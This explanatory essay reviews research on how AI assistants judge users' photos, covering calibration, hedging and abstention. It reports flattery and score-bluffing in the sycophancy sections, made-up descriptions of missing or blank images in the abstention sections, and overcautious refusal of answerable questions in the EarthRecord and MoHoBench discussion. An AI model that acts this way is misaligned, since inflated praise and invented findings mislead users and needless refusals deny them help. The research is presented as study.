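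A photo of a painting, like a photo of a mole, doesn't show its true size. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) describes a test of how models handle size. Researchers photographed two objects of the same type twice, once from closer to each object, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which was physically larger. In 23 of 35 pairs, its two answers contradicted each other, so at least one had to be wrong. Even where the photo didn't settle the question, the model was at fault for being overconfident, because it could have declined to answer.

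Models may also rate a photo as good because it is striking. In *Lost in Read-out*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared people's ratings of photos with five open models' answers about whether the photos were of good or poor quality. All five models gave colourfulness too much weight and sharpness too little. The models had better information about quality than their answers reflected. When the researchers read quality directly from the numbers inside each model's vision component, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.92 with people's ratings on one collection, compared with 0.54 to 0.80 for the models' answers.

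The researchers rewrote a single unit in the last layer to test whether the loss came from the last step, where a model turns its internal numbers into words. This closed most of the gap on that collection, but it did not help with yes-or-no questions. The five models are fairly small, and the test used ordinary photos, not photos of artwork. If larger assistants have the same bias, a painter could get a better verdict just by making the phone photo more vivid.

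### Faults that models overlook

An assistant can miss a fault that anyone could check, because models tend to report what is typical instead of what is in the image. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), a test on medical images of unusual anatomy, models counted five fingers in 74% of cases where there were more. Telling them that rare variants were possible helped only modestly. A portrait painter who asks "are the eyes level?" may therefore get a slightly better answer than one who asks "what do you think?", but the model can still describe a typical face instead of the painted one.

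*Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) tested whether models could find something researchers had pasted into the wrong place in a scene. GPT-5, on a low reasoning setting, succeeded 34.2% of the time, compared with 7.9% for random guessing. When nothing was out of place, it still picked the item counted as correct 13.7% of the time, so some of its successes were probably luck. GPT-5 is an old model, so newer assistants would probably do better.

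### Models that score art

To help American art teachers, some of whom have around 500 pupils, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, to score and critique paintings as experts would. Their paper, *Fine-Tuning a Large Vision-Language Model for Artwork's Scoring and Critique*, used 750 children's paintings from a stock-image site, 200 works by various artists, many of them unknown, and 50 masterpieces, including the *Mona Lisa*. Two experts scored every painting for originality, colour, texture, composition and content, with a total out of 100, and wrote critiques. The researchers trained the model on 800 of the paintings to predict the average score and write a critique.

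On the other 200 paintings, the model's scores were off by an average of 3.95 points, and their correlation with the experts' scores was 0.975. The 96% accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report is 100 minus the average error, not the share of paintings the model scored correctly.

The mix of paintings made the task easier than it sounds. Take a made-up example in which the children's paintings averaged 45 points, the other artists' 75 and the masterpieces 95, with a standard deviation of 8 points within each group. A model that could only identify a painting's group, and gave it the group's average, would reach a correlation of about 0.89 and be off by about 6 points on average. A high correlation across all 200 paintings is therefore little evidence of how well the model compares one child's painting with another's, which is what a teacher needs. The near-perfect agreement between the two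 experts (0.99) is probably partly due to the same mix.

The model also received a written description of each painting. The descriptions of the masterpieces drew on art-history notes, which could easily reveal that a work was famous. Zhang and colleagues warn that the sample is small and that most of the children's paintings come from English-speaking countries.

The critiques are harder to assess. They scored 0.798 for similarity in meaning to the experts' critiques, but a high similarity score doesn't guarantee a good critique. In *CArtBench* (2026), models writing about Chinese art scored 0.87 to 0.89 on a similar measure, yet the best model achieved only about 37% of the human writers' overall score. That overall score partly rewards using the same words as the expert, so it may underrate a good critique that makes different points. Still, the models seem to have captured the general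 idea but missed much of the specific detail.

Guidance can help models judge artwork. *HanMoVLM* (2026) had models follow the steps an expert takes when judging a Chinese painting, which improved Gemini 3 Flash's performance by 18.7% and that of a small Qwen model by 146%. *Local Brushstroke Quality Assessment via Vision-Language Feedback* (2026) narrows the question by having models compare a marked calligraphy stroke in before and after photos, score the change from −2 to +2 and give a reason. Someone practising any craft can do something similar by sending two attempts and asking about one technique.

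Yu and colleagues had fifteen models write critiques of 294 artworks from six traditions. The critiques covered everything from colours and technique to symbolism, history and philosophy. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored them against critiques by experts. Scores ranged from 3.01 out of 5 for DeepSeek-VL2 to 4.27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models differed least in the quality of their prose and most in the depth of their interpretation, so a painter can learn little about how good a critique is from how fluently it is written.

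Thirteen of the fifteen models scored higher on Western art, and across all the models, critiques of Chinese art scored 0.39 points lower. However, these results depend on one model's scoring. When the researchers tried using two models as judges, their scores disagreed too much to average reliably.

The study also ranks eight models from lenient to strict. GPT-4o gave the highest average mark, 4.52 out of 5, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the lowest, 3.42. The models were marking written critiques, not artworks, so the ranking doesn't show that GPT-4o would mark someone's painting more leniently.

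### High scores without evidence

A model should base its score on details it can identify in the picture. *SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested whether models do this, using 173,810 AI-generated portraits of fantasy characters. Six small open models each compared every portrait with its written description, scored the match from 0 to 100 and gave a reason in under 40 words. One description called for a twelve-foot figure in flowing clothes decorated with nature, but the portrait showed a person in modern formal wear. Qwen2-VL scored it 100 and LFM2-VL 95, while three other models scored it 0.

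The researchers propose a "bluffing coefficient" to measure the gap between a score and the evidence cited for it:

B = S ÷ 100 − R⁺ + R⁻

S is the score. R⁺ is the share of the description's details that the model's reason mentions as present, with distinctive details counting for more, and R⁻ is the share it mentions as missing. If a model gives a score of 85 and its reason confirms 45% of the details, B is 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40. A value of B near zero is supposed to mean the score fits the evidence.

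The formula also penalises honest criticism. If a model gives a poor match 20 points, confirms 10% of the details and correctly reports that 30% are missing, B is 0.20 − 0.10 + 0.30, which is again 0.40.

The study's main result is the rate of sycophantic evaluations, which doesn't depend on the coefficient. Shah and colleagues counted an evaluation as sycophantic if the score was at least 70, the model's reason confirmed less than 30% of the details in the description, and the model hadn't just copied the description. The rate ranged from 6.0% for LLaVA-1.6, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), to 22.3% for LFM2-VL, with 450 million. But the descriptions were typically 150 to 250 words long, so a model could judge a match fairly and still not have room to mention 30% of the details. Two experts reviewed 10,000 of the classifications using the description, score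 and reason, but apparently not the picture.

Nobody in this test had made the portraits or hoped for a high score, and the scores measured how well a portrait matched a description, not how good it was. The results therefore show small models giving higher scores than the pictures supported, rather than flattering a user. They still suggest that it's useful to ask an assistant what in the picture supports its verdict and then check that it's there.

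*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measured flattery more directly, though only in text. It compared how much a model praised someone's answer with how much praise the answer deserved, given its quality and the person's expected ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised 41.9% of answers to moral questions but only 0.3% of answers to chemistry questions. Like moral questions, art has no answer key, so excessive praise may well be common there too.

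### Telling the model who made it

People who send a photo of a painting often mention that they painted it. No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of that claim by showing a model the same image once as the user's own work and once as someone else's. A good test would keep the rest of the message identical, because Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that models' feedback on writing changes with how users say they feel about it.

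The closest experiment also used writing. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) asked people and AI models to judge passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and imitations by GPT-4, with correct authorship labels, swapped labels or none. Both groups favoured passages labelled as human. In a second study with 14 models, this bias averaged 25.8 percentage points, and evaluators praised or criticised the same features depending on the label. *AesBiasBench* (2025) uses images, but it varies the demographic group the model is told to represent, not who made the picture.

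People's opinions of pictures can follow labels in the same way. PetaPixel's *Someone Shared a Real Monet Painting as AI and Asked for Critiques* (2026) quotes people who said the painting had too little contrast and inconsistent colours, and looked like wallpaper. Labels can therefore bias the reference standard as well as the models. The experts in Zhang and colleagues' study must have recognised the *Mona Lisa*, and its fame may have raised the scores they gave it.

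### Feedback for artists and descriptions for families

In *Artly*, Rajabli, Wiethoff and Zhang (2026) built a feedback tool on GPT-4o mini and had 38 digital artists try it on their own illustrations. The artists could show the tool what they were aiming for by choosing reference pictures, from which it extracted style tags such as "warm tones". They could also set their level of expertise and ask for more technical or more creative feedback. The tool gave positive comments first, then suggested improvements, and finally gave detailed steps, such as how to correct a portrait's eye line in drawing software.

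Most participants liked the AI's feedback, and 25 specifically described it as helpful. The three who said it was unhelpful rated themselves as advanced or professional. One professional objected that there was no way to tell whether the AI understood the artist's vision. Rajabli and colleagues think a stronger model would only partly solve this, because experts have very specific intentions that they find hard to put into words.

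The first author, a professional artist with a large online following, recruited the participants through his own network, which may have made them kinder. The study also relied on their opinions and did not measure whether their art improved.

The way an assistant words a suggestion can affect whether the finished work reflects the maker's taste or the assistant's. In *VizCrit* (2026), 36 novice designers used a tool that commented on their layouts. Those given ready-made fixes acted on 82% of the comments they viewed, compared with 42% for those who only had problems pointed out. Some followed fixes that confused them. A ready-made fix is fine for a crooked line, but for something like colour, an assistant should probably describe the effect and leave the choice to the maker.

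Even describing a child's artwork can mean guessing what the child intended. *ArtInsight* (Chheda-Kothary, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents an app that describes children's drawings to blind and low-vision relatives. The app instructs GPT-4o to describe what is visible instead of interpreting it. For example, it should mention a frown and falling tears rather than say that a person appears sad. The instructions also rule out belittling phrases like "simple stick figures". The child can record an explanation, which the app uses to update the description.

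Five families compared ArtInsight with Be My AI, a popular app for describing photos. The adults rated ArtInsight's descriptions as more useful (4.7 against 3.6 out of 5) and about equally accurate. But when ArtInsight cautiously called a boy's drawing of a dog a "creature", his father said he would have preferred a guess, even with only a 50% chance of being right. "A four-legged animal, possibly a dog" would have offered a guess without stating it as fact. Both apps also missed things only the children could point out, such as the fact that one girl's drawing was unfinished.

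### One portrait, two people

Suppose an amateur paints a forward-facing portrait of their sister and sends a photo of it. On the canvas, the pupils are 64 millimetres apart horizontally, and the one on the right of the picture is 7 millimetres too high to line up with the other eye and the mouth.

If a portrait of someone's sister has one eye 7 mm higher than the other and the eyes are 64 mm apart, an assistant can't measure those distances in millimetres from a photo, but it can compare proportions. The height difference is about 11% of the distance between the eyes, which tilts the line through the pupils by about 6 degrees relative to the mouth. Tilting the phone rotates the eyes and mouth equally, so the angle between them stays the same. Photographing the canvas from one side can change that angle, so the photo should be taken straight on. A photo of the sister would also help, in case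 her own eyes are uneven.

The assistant sees that one eye in the painting sits too high for the rest of the face. This is a fault because the painter wanted a likeness. The assistant's verdict depends on what the painter wants to do next.

| | A beginner who wants to improve | Someone applying to art school |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The right eye is too high by about a tenth of the distance between the eyes | The same |
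| Standard | The painter's earlier work and what beginners usually manage | The school's requirements and other applicants' work |
| Emphasis | How to avoid the error next time | Whether the portrait belongs in the portfolio |
| Advice | Draw a light guideline through both eyes before adding detail, and check the sketch in a mirror | Correct the eye or choose a stronger piece, then check the other portraits for the same error |

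The assistant can also tell the beginner what went well, as long as the praise is true and specific, such as that the shadow under the chin makes the head look solid. The same comment may deserve less weight for the applicant, because Vennemeyer and colleagues are probably right that praise should depend partly on what someone can be expected to do. But the assistant should tell both painters about the eye. It shouldn't leave this out to encourage the beginner, because it's the most useful part of the answer.

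When an art school applicant shares a portrait from their portfolio, the assistant should not estimate their chances of admission from it. The assistant hasn't seen the rest of the portfolio or the competition, and schools differ in how much they value accurate drawing. If the portrait's eyes are uneven and the applicant says this was deliberate, the assistant can ask where else the portrait uses distortion, because admissions reviewers would probably see a single raised eye in an otherwise careful likeness as a mistake.

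## How sure the model is, and how it says so

An assistant can be fairly sure that a painted eye sits too high and much less sure why a leaf has turned yellow. The person asking can tell which answers to rely on only if the assistant expresses more confidence when it is more likely to be right. Often it doesn't, and readers also misjudge how much confidence its wording expresses.

### Measuring calibration

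A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence c,

P(right | confidence = c) = c

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. To check this, researchers group many answers by stated confidence and work out the share of right answers in each group. A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical one. A well-calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

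Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (nₘ ÷ N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, N is the total number of answers, confₘ is the group's average confidence, and accₘ is the fraction of the group's answers that are right. Suppose a model diagnoses 50 sick plants whose problems a laboratory has confirmed.

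| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 |

The last column adds up to an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.17. All three points lie below the diagonal, and the gap is widest where stated confidence is highest.

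A model's stated confidence can have a low ECE and still not show which answers to doubt. This model got 31 of 50 diagnoses right, or 62%. If it had stated 62% every time, its ECE would be zero, but owners couldn't tell which diagnoses to doubt. Researchers also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The 31 right and 19 wrong answers form 589 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 242 of them, and the two tie in 205. The AUC is therefore 344.5 ÷ 589, or 0.58, so this model's confidence is a poor guide to its mistakes.

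### Confidence on patients' skin photos

Dolphin and Knowles tested the accuracy and confidence of three low- to mid-priced models on photos that people had taken of their own skin. The models were Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The photos came from SCIN, a public collection in which up to three American dermatologists reviewed each case. Each dermatologist listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5.

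In each of 78 cases, Dolphin and Knowles compared one dermatologist's list of diagnoses with the lists of the other two. They then compared each model's list with the same two lists, allowing the model only as many diagnoses as the first dermatologist had given. They did this for each of the three dermatologists, making 234 comparisons. The table shows how often each list agreed with the two it was compared with when the models had only the photos.

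| What counted as agreement | Dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis is on either colleague's list | 74.4% | 68.4% | 56.8% | 55.1% |
| First diagnosis is on either colleague's list | 58.1% | 55.1% | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Any diagnosis is on both colleagues' lists | 30.8% | 30.8% | 24.8% | 19.2% |
| First diagnosis matches the colleagues' combined first choice | 28.6% | 29.1% | 21.8% | 17.1% |

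Gemini 3 Flash, the cheapest of the three, matched the dermatologist on the two strictest measures and trailed by three to six points on the others. With only 78 cases, both the tie and the gaps could easily be chance. The matching software could not link about a tenth of Claude's diagnoses to any condition in SCIN, so Claude's scores are somewhat too low. Dolphin and Knowles estimate that this lowered its score in the last row by about five points.

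The test was hard enough that the dermatologist scored only 28.6%. SCIN has 370 categories and treats a fungal infection on the foot and the same infection on the trunk as different conditions, so a near miss scored nothing. The cases were also harder than average. The public files merge the three dermatologists' diagnoses into one list, and Dolphin and Knowles could work out who had given which diagnosis in only 78 of 318 usable cases. In those 78, the dermatologists tended to be less sure and to list more conditions.

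Adding the patient's age, symptoms and other details raised Claude's scores on all four measures but lowered Gemini's on all four, though some of these changes may be due to chance.

Across all 318 cases, the models rated their confidence in their leading diagnosis at 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 on average, and the ratings varied little from case to case. They gave about the same ratings for rashes that puzzled the dermatologists as for rashes the dermatologists found easy. The correlation between the model's confidence and the dermatologists' was 0.05 for GPT-4o mini, 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

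When Gemini 3 Flash rated a diagnosis 5 out of 5, at least one of the dermatologists had listed that diagnosis 67% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini. Dolphin and Knowles call this overconfidence because they read 5 out of 5 as 100% and 4 out of 5 as 80%, which is reasonable but not the only way to read the scale. The flat ratings are a bigger problem because they would be just as unhelpful however the scale was read.

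Across all the diagnoses on the models' lists, higher ratings went with more agreement, probably because the models gave lower ratings to their second and third guesses, which were less often right. The ratings can therefore help rank the possible explanations for one rash, but they hardly help distinguish a rash that is easy to diagnose from a hard one.

### Why a confidence threshold fails

A clinic might want to let a model handle the cases it rates with high confidence and send the rest to a doctor. Suppose that in 100 cases, the model rates its confidence in its leading diagnosis as 3 in three cases, 4 in 80 and 5 in 17. These numbers are made up, but they fit the average and spread that Dolphin and Knowles measured. A doctor would see three patients if the clinic referred every case rated below 4, and 83 if it referred every case rated below 5. Neither cut-off picks out the hard cases,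 because the ratings are almost unrelated to difficulty.

Dolphin and Knowles measured difficulty by the dermatologists' confidence, so the cases they counted as hard may not be the ones a model struggles with. But ratings that vary this little can't separate many cases, however difficulty is measured. Confidence in the leading diagnosis is also the wrong number to use for a mole, because the decision to see a doctor depends on the chance of cancer, even when another diagnosis is more likely.

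A confidence threshold can work if a model is less confident when it is wrong. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, on written legal questions. When none of the options was correct, the model still picked one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Still, ignoring every answer below 0.90 removed enough wrong picks to bring the model level with systems designed for such decisions. Finding a good threshold required questions with known answers, which someone with a single photo of a rash does not have.

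### Stated confidence in newer models

Stronger models give more informative confidence ratings, at least on some tasks. In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models decades of satellite data and asked questions such as whether a forest had shrunk. The models could run code and view images, and rated their confidence from 0 to 1. The AUC of these ratings was 0.79 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, but only 0.67 for Gemini 3 Flash, the best performer on the skin photos.

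The same stated confidence also meant different things from different models. Gemini 3 Flash gave a confidence of at least 0.9 in 89.1% of its answers, and 84.9% of those were right. Claude Opus 5.5 gave one that high in only 1.9% of its answers, and all of those were right. Even when its stated confidence was below 0.7, it was right 79.0% of the time. So someone who switches assistants can't assume that "70% sure" still means the same thing. The exact figures come from long analyses of satellite data and won't carry over to phone photos, but the models probably differ there too.

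When researchers altered one satellite's readings so that unchanged land seemed to have changed, about half of the model's correct answers became wrong. In those cases, its average confidence fell only from 0.86 to 0.79, although other satellites' readings could have exposed the problem. A warm bulb that makes a healthy leaf look yellow might mislead an assistant in the same way.

Poor image quality has a similar effect. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) describes an earlier test of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, three models that are now old. The models' calibration got worse as researchers added more noise, blur or compression, and they stayed overconfident throughout.

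Training can improve calibration without making a model check the photo more carefully. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) changed parts of a model's written reasoning and measured whether its confidence in what it had seen changed too. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, this confidence hardly changed in 64% to 73% of cases before training meant to improve calibration, and in 70% to 79% afterward. Such a model may have learned roughly how often it is right on a type of question, which is less useful to an owner than knowing whether it is right about the photo they sent.

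### When models decline to answer

MoHoBench, a test of unanswerable questions by Zhu and colleagues, found an average refusal rate of 21.3% across 28 models. But the rates ranged from 7.4% for QVQ-72B-Preview to 55.3% for Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, two models of similar size. Most models declined fewer than 5% of the subjective questions, the type where declining is least clearly the right response.

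A model that declines more often doesn't necessarily give better reasons for declining. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision declined the most but scored lowest for its reasons and for overall helpfulness. Zhu and colleagues also trained the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples of honest refusals. Its refusal rate on these questions rose from 28.9% to 98.9%, but the average score for its reasons fell from 6.99 to 3.10 out of 10. Without a good reason, an owner doesn't know what to photograph or check next.

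Zhu and colleagues also degraded some of the images. Adding random noise generally made five models decline less often, perhaps because they could still make out part of the scene and treated that as enough to answer. An owner who sends a grainy photo needs the assistant to decline more often.

*How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* tested MedGemma-4B on images in which the skin lesion was covered. The model still gave a diagnosis for 88% of them, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When told to describe the visible features before deciding, it declined to diagnose 72% of them, up from 12%.

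The instruction also improved the model's accuracy on ordinary photos, so it did more than make the model reluctant to answer. Anyone can add a similar request to a message. However, MedGemma-4B still diagnosed more than a quarter of the covered lesions, and it should be much easier to notice that a lesion is covered than that a visible one is ambiguous.

In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) asked nine open models 1,000 questions each and replaced the photos with a black rectangle, random noise or an unrelated picture. With the black rectangle, the models refused in 47.8% of cases. In another 28.1%, the missing picture clearly affected the model's internal calculations, but the model made up an answer anyway. In most of the remaining cases, the output was nearly the same with or without the real photo. Hong and Quan have withdrawn the 75.9% that earlier versions of the paper gave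 instead of 28.1%, because it counted many refusals as made-up answers.

Qwen3-VL-32B made up an answer for 1.1% of the black rectangles and Molmo2-4B for 99.4%. But even Qwen3-VL-32B described things that weren't there for 14.3% of the unrelated pictures. An owner's inadequate photo is usually more like an unrelated picture than a black rectangle, since it contains plenty to describe but not the detail needed to answer the question. Tests with blank images therefore probably make models look more careful than they are with real photos.

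### Answers about photos that never arrived

Sometimes a photo fails to upload and the model receives only the words. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *MIRAGE: The Illusion of Visual Understanding*, which is unrelated to the plant test called MIRAGE. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average.

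Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, asked three newer models to diagnose a "skin mole" in a message that said one image was attached when none was. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never gave a diagnosis. GPT-5.4 gave one in about half of cases when the message included the person's age, sex and race. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every time when the message contained no personal details, but it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 replies to a 65-year-old white man. Melanoma is more common in that group, but most of their moles are harmless, so the base rate does not justify the diagnosis. When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", Claude refused all 100 times.

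In 62 of those 94 replies, Claude acknowledged in its explanation that there was no image but still entered melanoma as the diagnosis. The replies had to follow a fixed form, but a model could leave the diagnosis blank. A health app that displays only the diagnosis would show the user "melanoma" without the caveat that there was no image.

### Abstention in late 2026

The strongest recent models decline unanswerable questions much more reliably, but some also decline questions they could answer. *EarthRecord* tested each model three times on 12 questions that couldn't be answered because the satellites had too few clear views. It also included 73 answerable questions about what had happened on the ground, such as whether a fire had burned an area.

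| Model | Declined when evidence was insufficient (36 tries) | Declined answerable questions about the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0.0% |

GPT-6 Astra declined every question it should have, but it also declined many that had an answer, nearly always without viewing an image. It declined 25 of the answerable questions in all three tries, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 12 of those right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol almost never declined an answerable question or answered one they should have declined.

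These results come from only twelve questions, and the test of abstention was fairly easy. The answer form always offered "insufficient evidence" as a choice. A model could also count the clear satellite images, but counting can't show whether a yellow leaf needs water or nitrogen. On photos of partly hidden objects, *Seeing Isn't Knowing* found no model that both declined more than 55% of the unanswerable questions and was right in more than 55% of the cases where it declined.

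Models may also detect missing evidence less often in a picture than in numbers. *Do Multimodal Models Decide Consistently on Equivalent Optical Spectra?* (2026) removed the decisive part of measurements of light and gave GPT-6 Luna the rest. On a low reasoning setting, the model always declined to answer when given a table of wavelengths in nanometres, but declined at most 19% of the time when given a graph. It never declined when the table used electronvolts, a unit of energy, so the problem is not limited to pictures. Each format had only 16 examples, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

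### How readers take hedges

Even a well-chosen hedge works only if readers interpret it correctly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced with different wordings.

| Opening words | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
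| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the figures are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. The 84% for "most likely" is still a concern. In the earlier example, overwatering was the most likely cause of the yellow leaves, with a probability of 0.54. An assistant could truthfully call it "most likely", but most readers would probably then act as if it were settled.

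*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in models' answers with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to possible answers. The 301 participants read text answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini and estimated the chance that each was right. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with about 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers' estimates. The models' normal wording left out useful information about how reliable their answers were.

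Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting mistakes. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34. A plant owner may therefore trust a diagnosis of a leaf spot more when it takes six paragraphs than when it takes one sentence, even if the guess behind it is equally weak.

Steyvers and colleagues then tried answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When they looked only at the cases where these words matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But the readers did not get more questions right themselves, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer. Similarly, a dog owner who reads a hedged diagnosis may doubt it without knowing the right one.

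The choice of pronoun may matter too. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them after seeing answers from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made participants less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. Their own answers became more accurate, apparently because they followed fewer of its mistakes, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant, perhaps because "it's not clear" sounds like a remark about medicine in general rather than about the system's answer.

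Hedges in the wrong place can lead people to reject right answers and accept wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports two tests of hedging. In the first, researchers put hedges on exactly the answers that were wrong. People accepted 34% of those answers, compared with 59% without hedges, and accepted right answers about as often as before. In the second, the AI system chose where to hedge, and 69% of its hedges fell on wrong answers. People accepted only 49% of the right answers it hedged by mistake, down from 87%, and slightly more of the wrong answers it left unhedged, although the differences in this test were not statistically significant.

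Probability words such as "likely" and "possible" also cause confusion, because people interpret them differently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models assign higher probabilities to such words than people do, with the largest difference for "possible". If models also use the words this way when writing, an assistant that calls a broken earth wire "possible" may mean a bigger risk than the homeowner understands. Adding a rough number, as in "possible, perhaps one chance in five", reduces the confusion if the model has some basis for the number.

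### Blanket disclaimers and specific hedges

A blanket disclaimer such as "I'm an AI and can make mistakes, so please consult a professional" fits any photo, so it doesn't help the reader decide which answers to doubt. A model that states 62% confidence every time has the same problem, even if 62% of its answers are right. The advice to consult a professional is also the same for a scratched table as for a sparking socket.

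When an assistant hedges specifically, it says what it is unsure about, why, and what would settle the question. Suppose someone photographs a crack in a wall and asks whether the house is moving. An assistant could reply: "The crack runs diagonally from the corner of the window. I can't tell whether it is still growing, because one photo shows only one moment. You could mark both ends in pencil, measure the width at the same point each month, and call a surveyor if it grows." The first sentence describes what is visible in the photo, so it needs no hedge. The homeowner learns which part is uncertain and can start checking it right away.

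*U-Lens* (2026) points out that people who notice uncertainty in a long answer still have to decide which uncertain parts matter, how those parts affect their task and what to do next. A hedge that only signals doubt leaves those decisions to the reader.

However, more detail about uncertainty does not always help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting errors. Marking uncertain relationships between parts of an answer made people click fewer links and search the web less. Readers may have felt that the checking had already been done. This is a good reason to include the third part of a specific hedge, a test the reader can carry out, though the experiment did not measure whether that would have fixed the problem.

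A specific hedge can also be wrong. An assistant that lacks the knowledge to answer might blame a blurry photo instead, and the owner would then waste time taking sharper pictures. Zhu and colleagues found poor reasons in refusals, which suggests that this could happen fairly often, at least with older models.

### Refusing or giving a best guess

An assistant has the strongest reason to refuse when a wrong answer could do serious harm and the photo lacks the evidence needed to judge. Readers rely heavily on confident wording, and a made-up finding can look exactly like a real one. Hong and Quan's reviewers examined 25 answers in which a model had made something up despite detecting that the image was blank, and 20 of them showed no sign of a problem. After a refusal, the person at least knows to look elsewhere.

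When a model declines more questions, it can also withhold answers it would have got right. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) proposes training a model to decline as many unanswerable questions as possible while limiting how many of its previously correct answers it may lose. That limit should be looser for gas pipes than for houseplants. Some people may also respond to a refusal by asking a less cautious app, and then the refusal doesn't protect them.

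A best guess with odds gives the owner more information than a bare guess or a refusal. For the yellow leaves, even a bare "overwatering" would be right about 54% of the time, so guessing would do more good than refusing as long as the harm from a wrong answer was less than about 1.2 times the benefit of a right one. If the assistant also gives the odds of all three causes, the owner can feel the soil before changing anything, which further reduces the harm from a wrong guess.

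This approach can make the odds look more exact than they are. A reader would reasonably take "54%" as a measurement, when it may rest on a rough base rate and a poorly calibrated model. "About even odds that it's too much water" is more honest. Some readers will also remember only the first cause on the list. And models may leave the odds out when people most need them, since *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models explained probabilities less often in more severe scenarios.

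For most plants, paintings and scratched bumpers, a best guess with rough odds is better, because mistakes do little harm and the owner can usually check. An assistant should refuse to say from a photo that a mole is harmless or a gas pipe is safe, but it can still report what it sees.

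## How the owner's words change the verdict

People rarely send a photo without words. Someone who photographs a mole might add "it has grown since May" and "I think it's fine, right?" The assistant should use the first remark because it adds a fact about the mole that a single photo can't show. It should give little weight to the second, which mostly reflects the answer the person hopes for.

### Evidence and pressure in one message

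Bayes' rule shows how much weight each remark deserves. Suppose the mole has a 2% chance of being cancer, and people with a cancerous mole report recent growth four times (a made-up figure) as often as people with a harmless one. A report of growth then multiplies the odds of cancer by four, from 2:98 to 8:98, so the probability rises to about 7.5%. People who can't tell a cancerous mole from a harmless one will write "I think it's fine" about equally often in both cases, so that remark should hardly change the odds.

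An opinion deserves more weight if people who hold it are often right. In the Brazilian comparison of owners with vets, 55% of the owners of overweight dogs thought their dog was thinner than it was. If nearly every owner of an ideal-weight dog says its weight is fine, then hearing an owner say so multiplies the odds that the dog is overweight by about 0.55. An assistant that saw a 50% chance that the dog was overweight should lower that only to about 35%. Hospital doctors' guesses about rashes deserved more weight, which is why notes suggesting a diagnosis helped GPT-4.1.

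Hope can also affect the facts that people report. Someone who says a mole hasn't changed may not have looked closely, so an older photo of it would be much better evidence.

### Agreement, praise and withheld criticism

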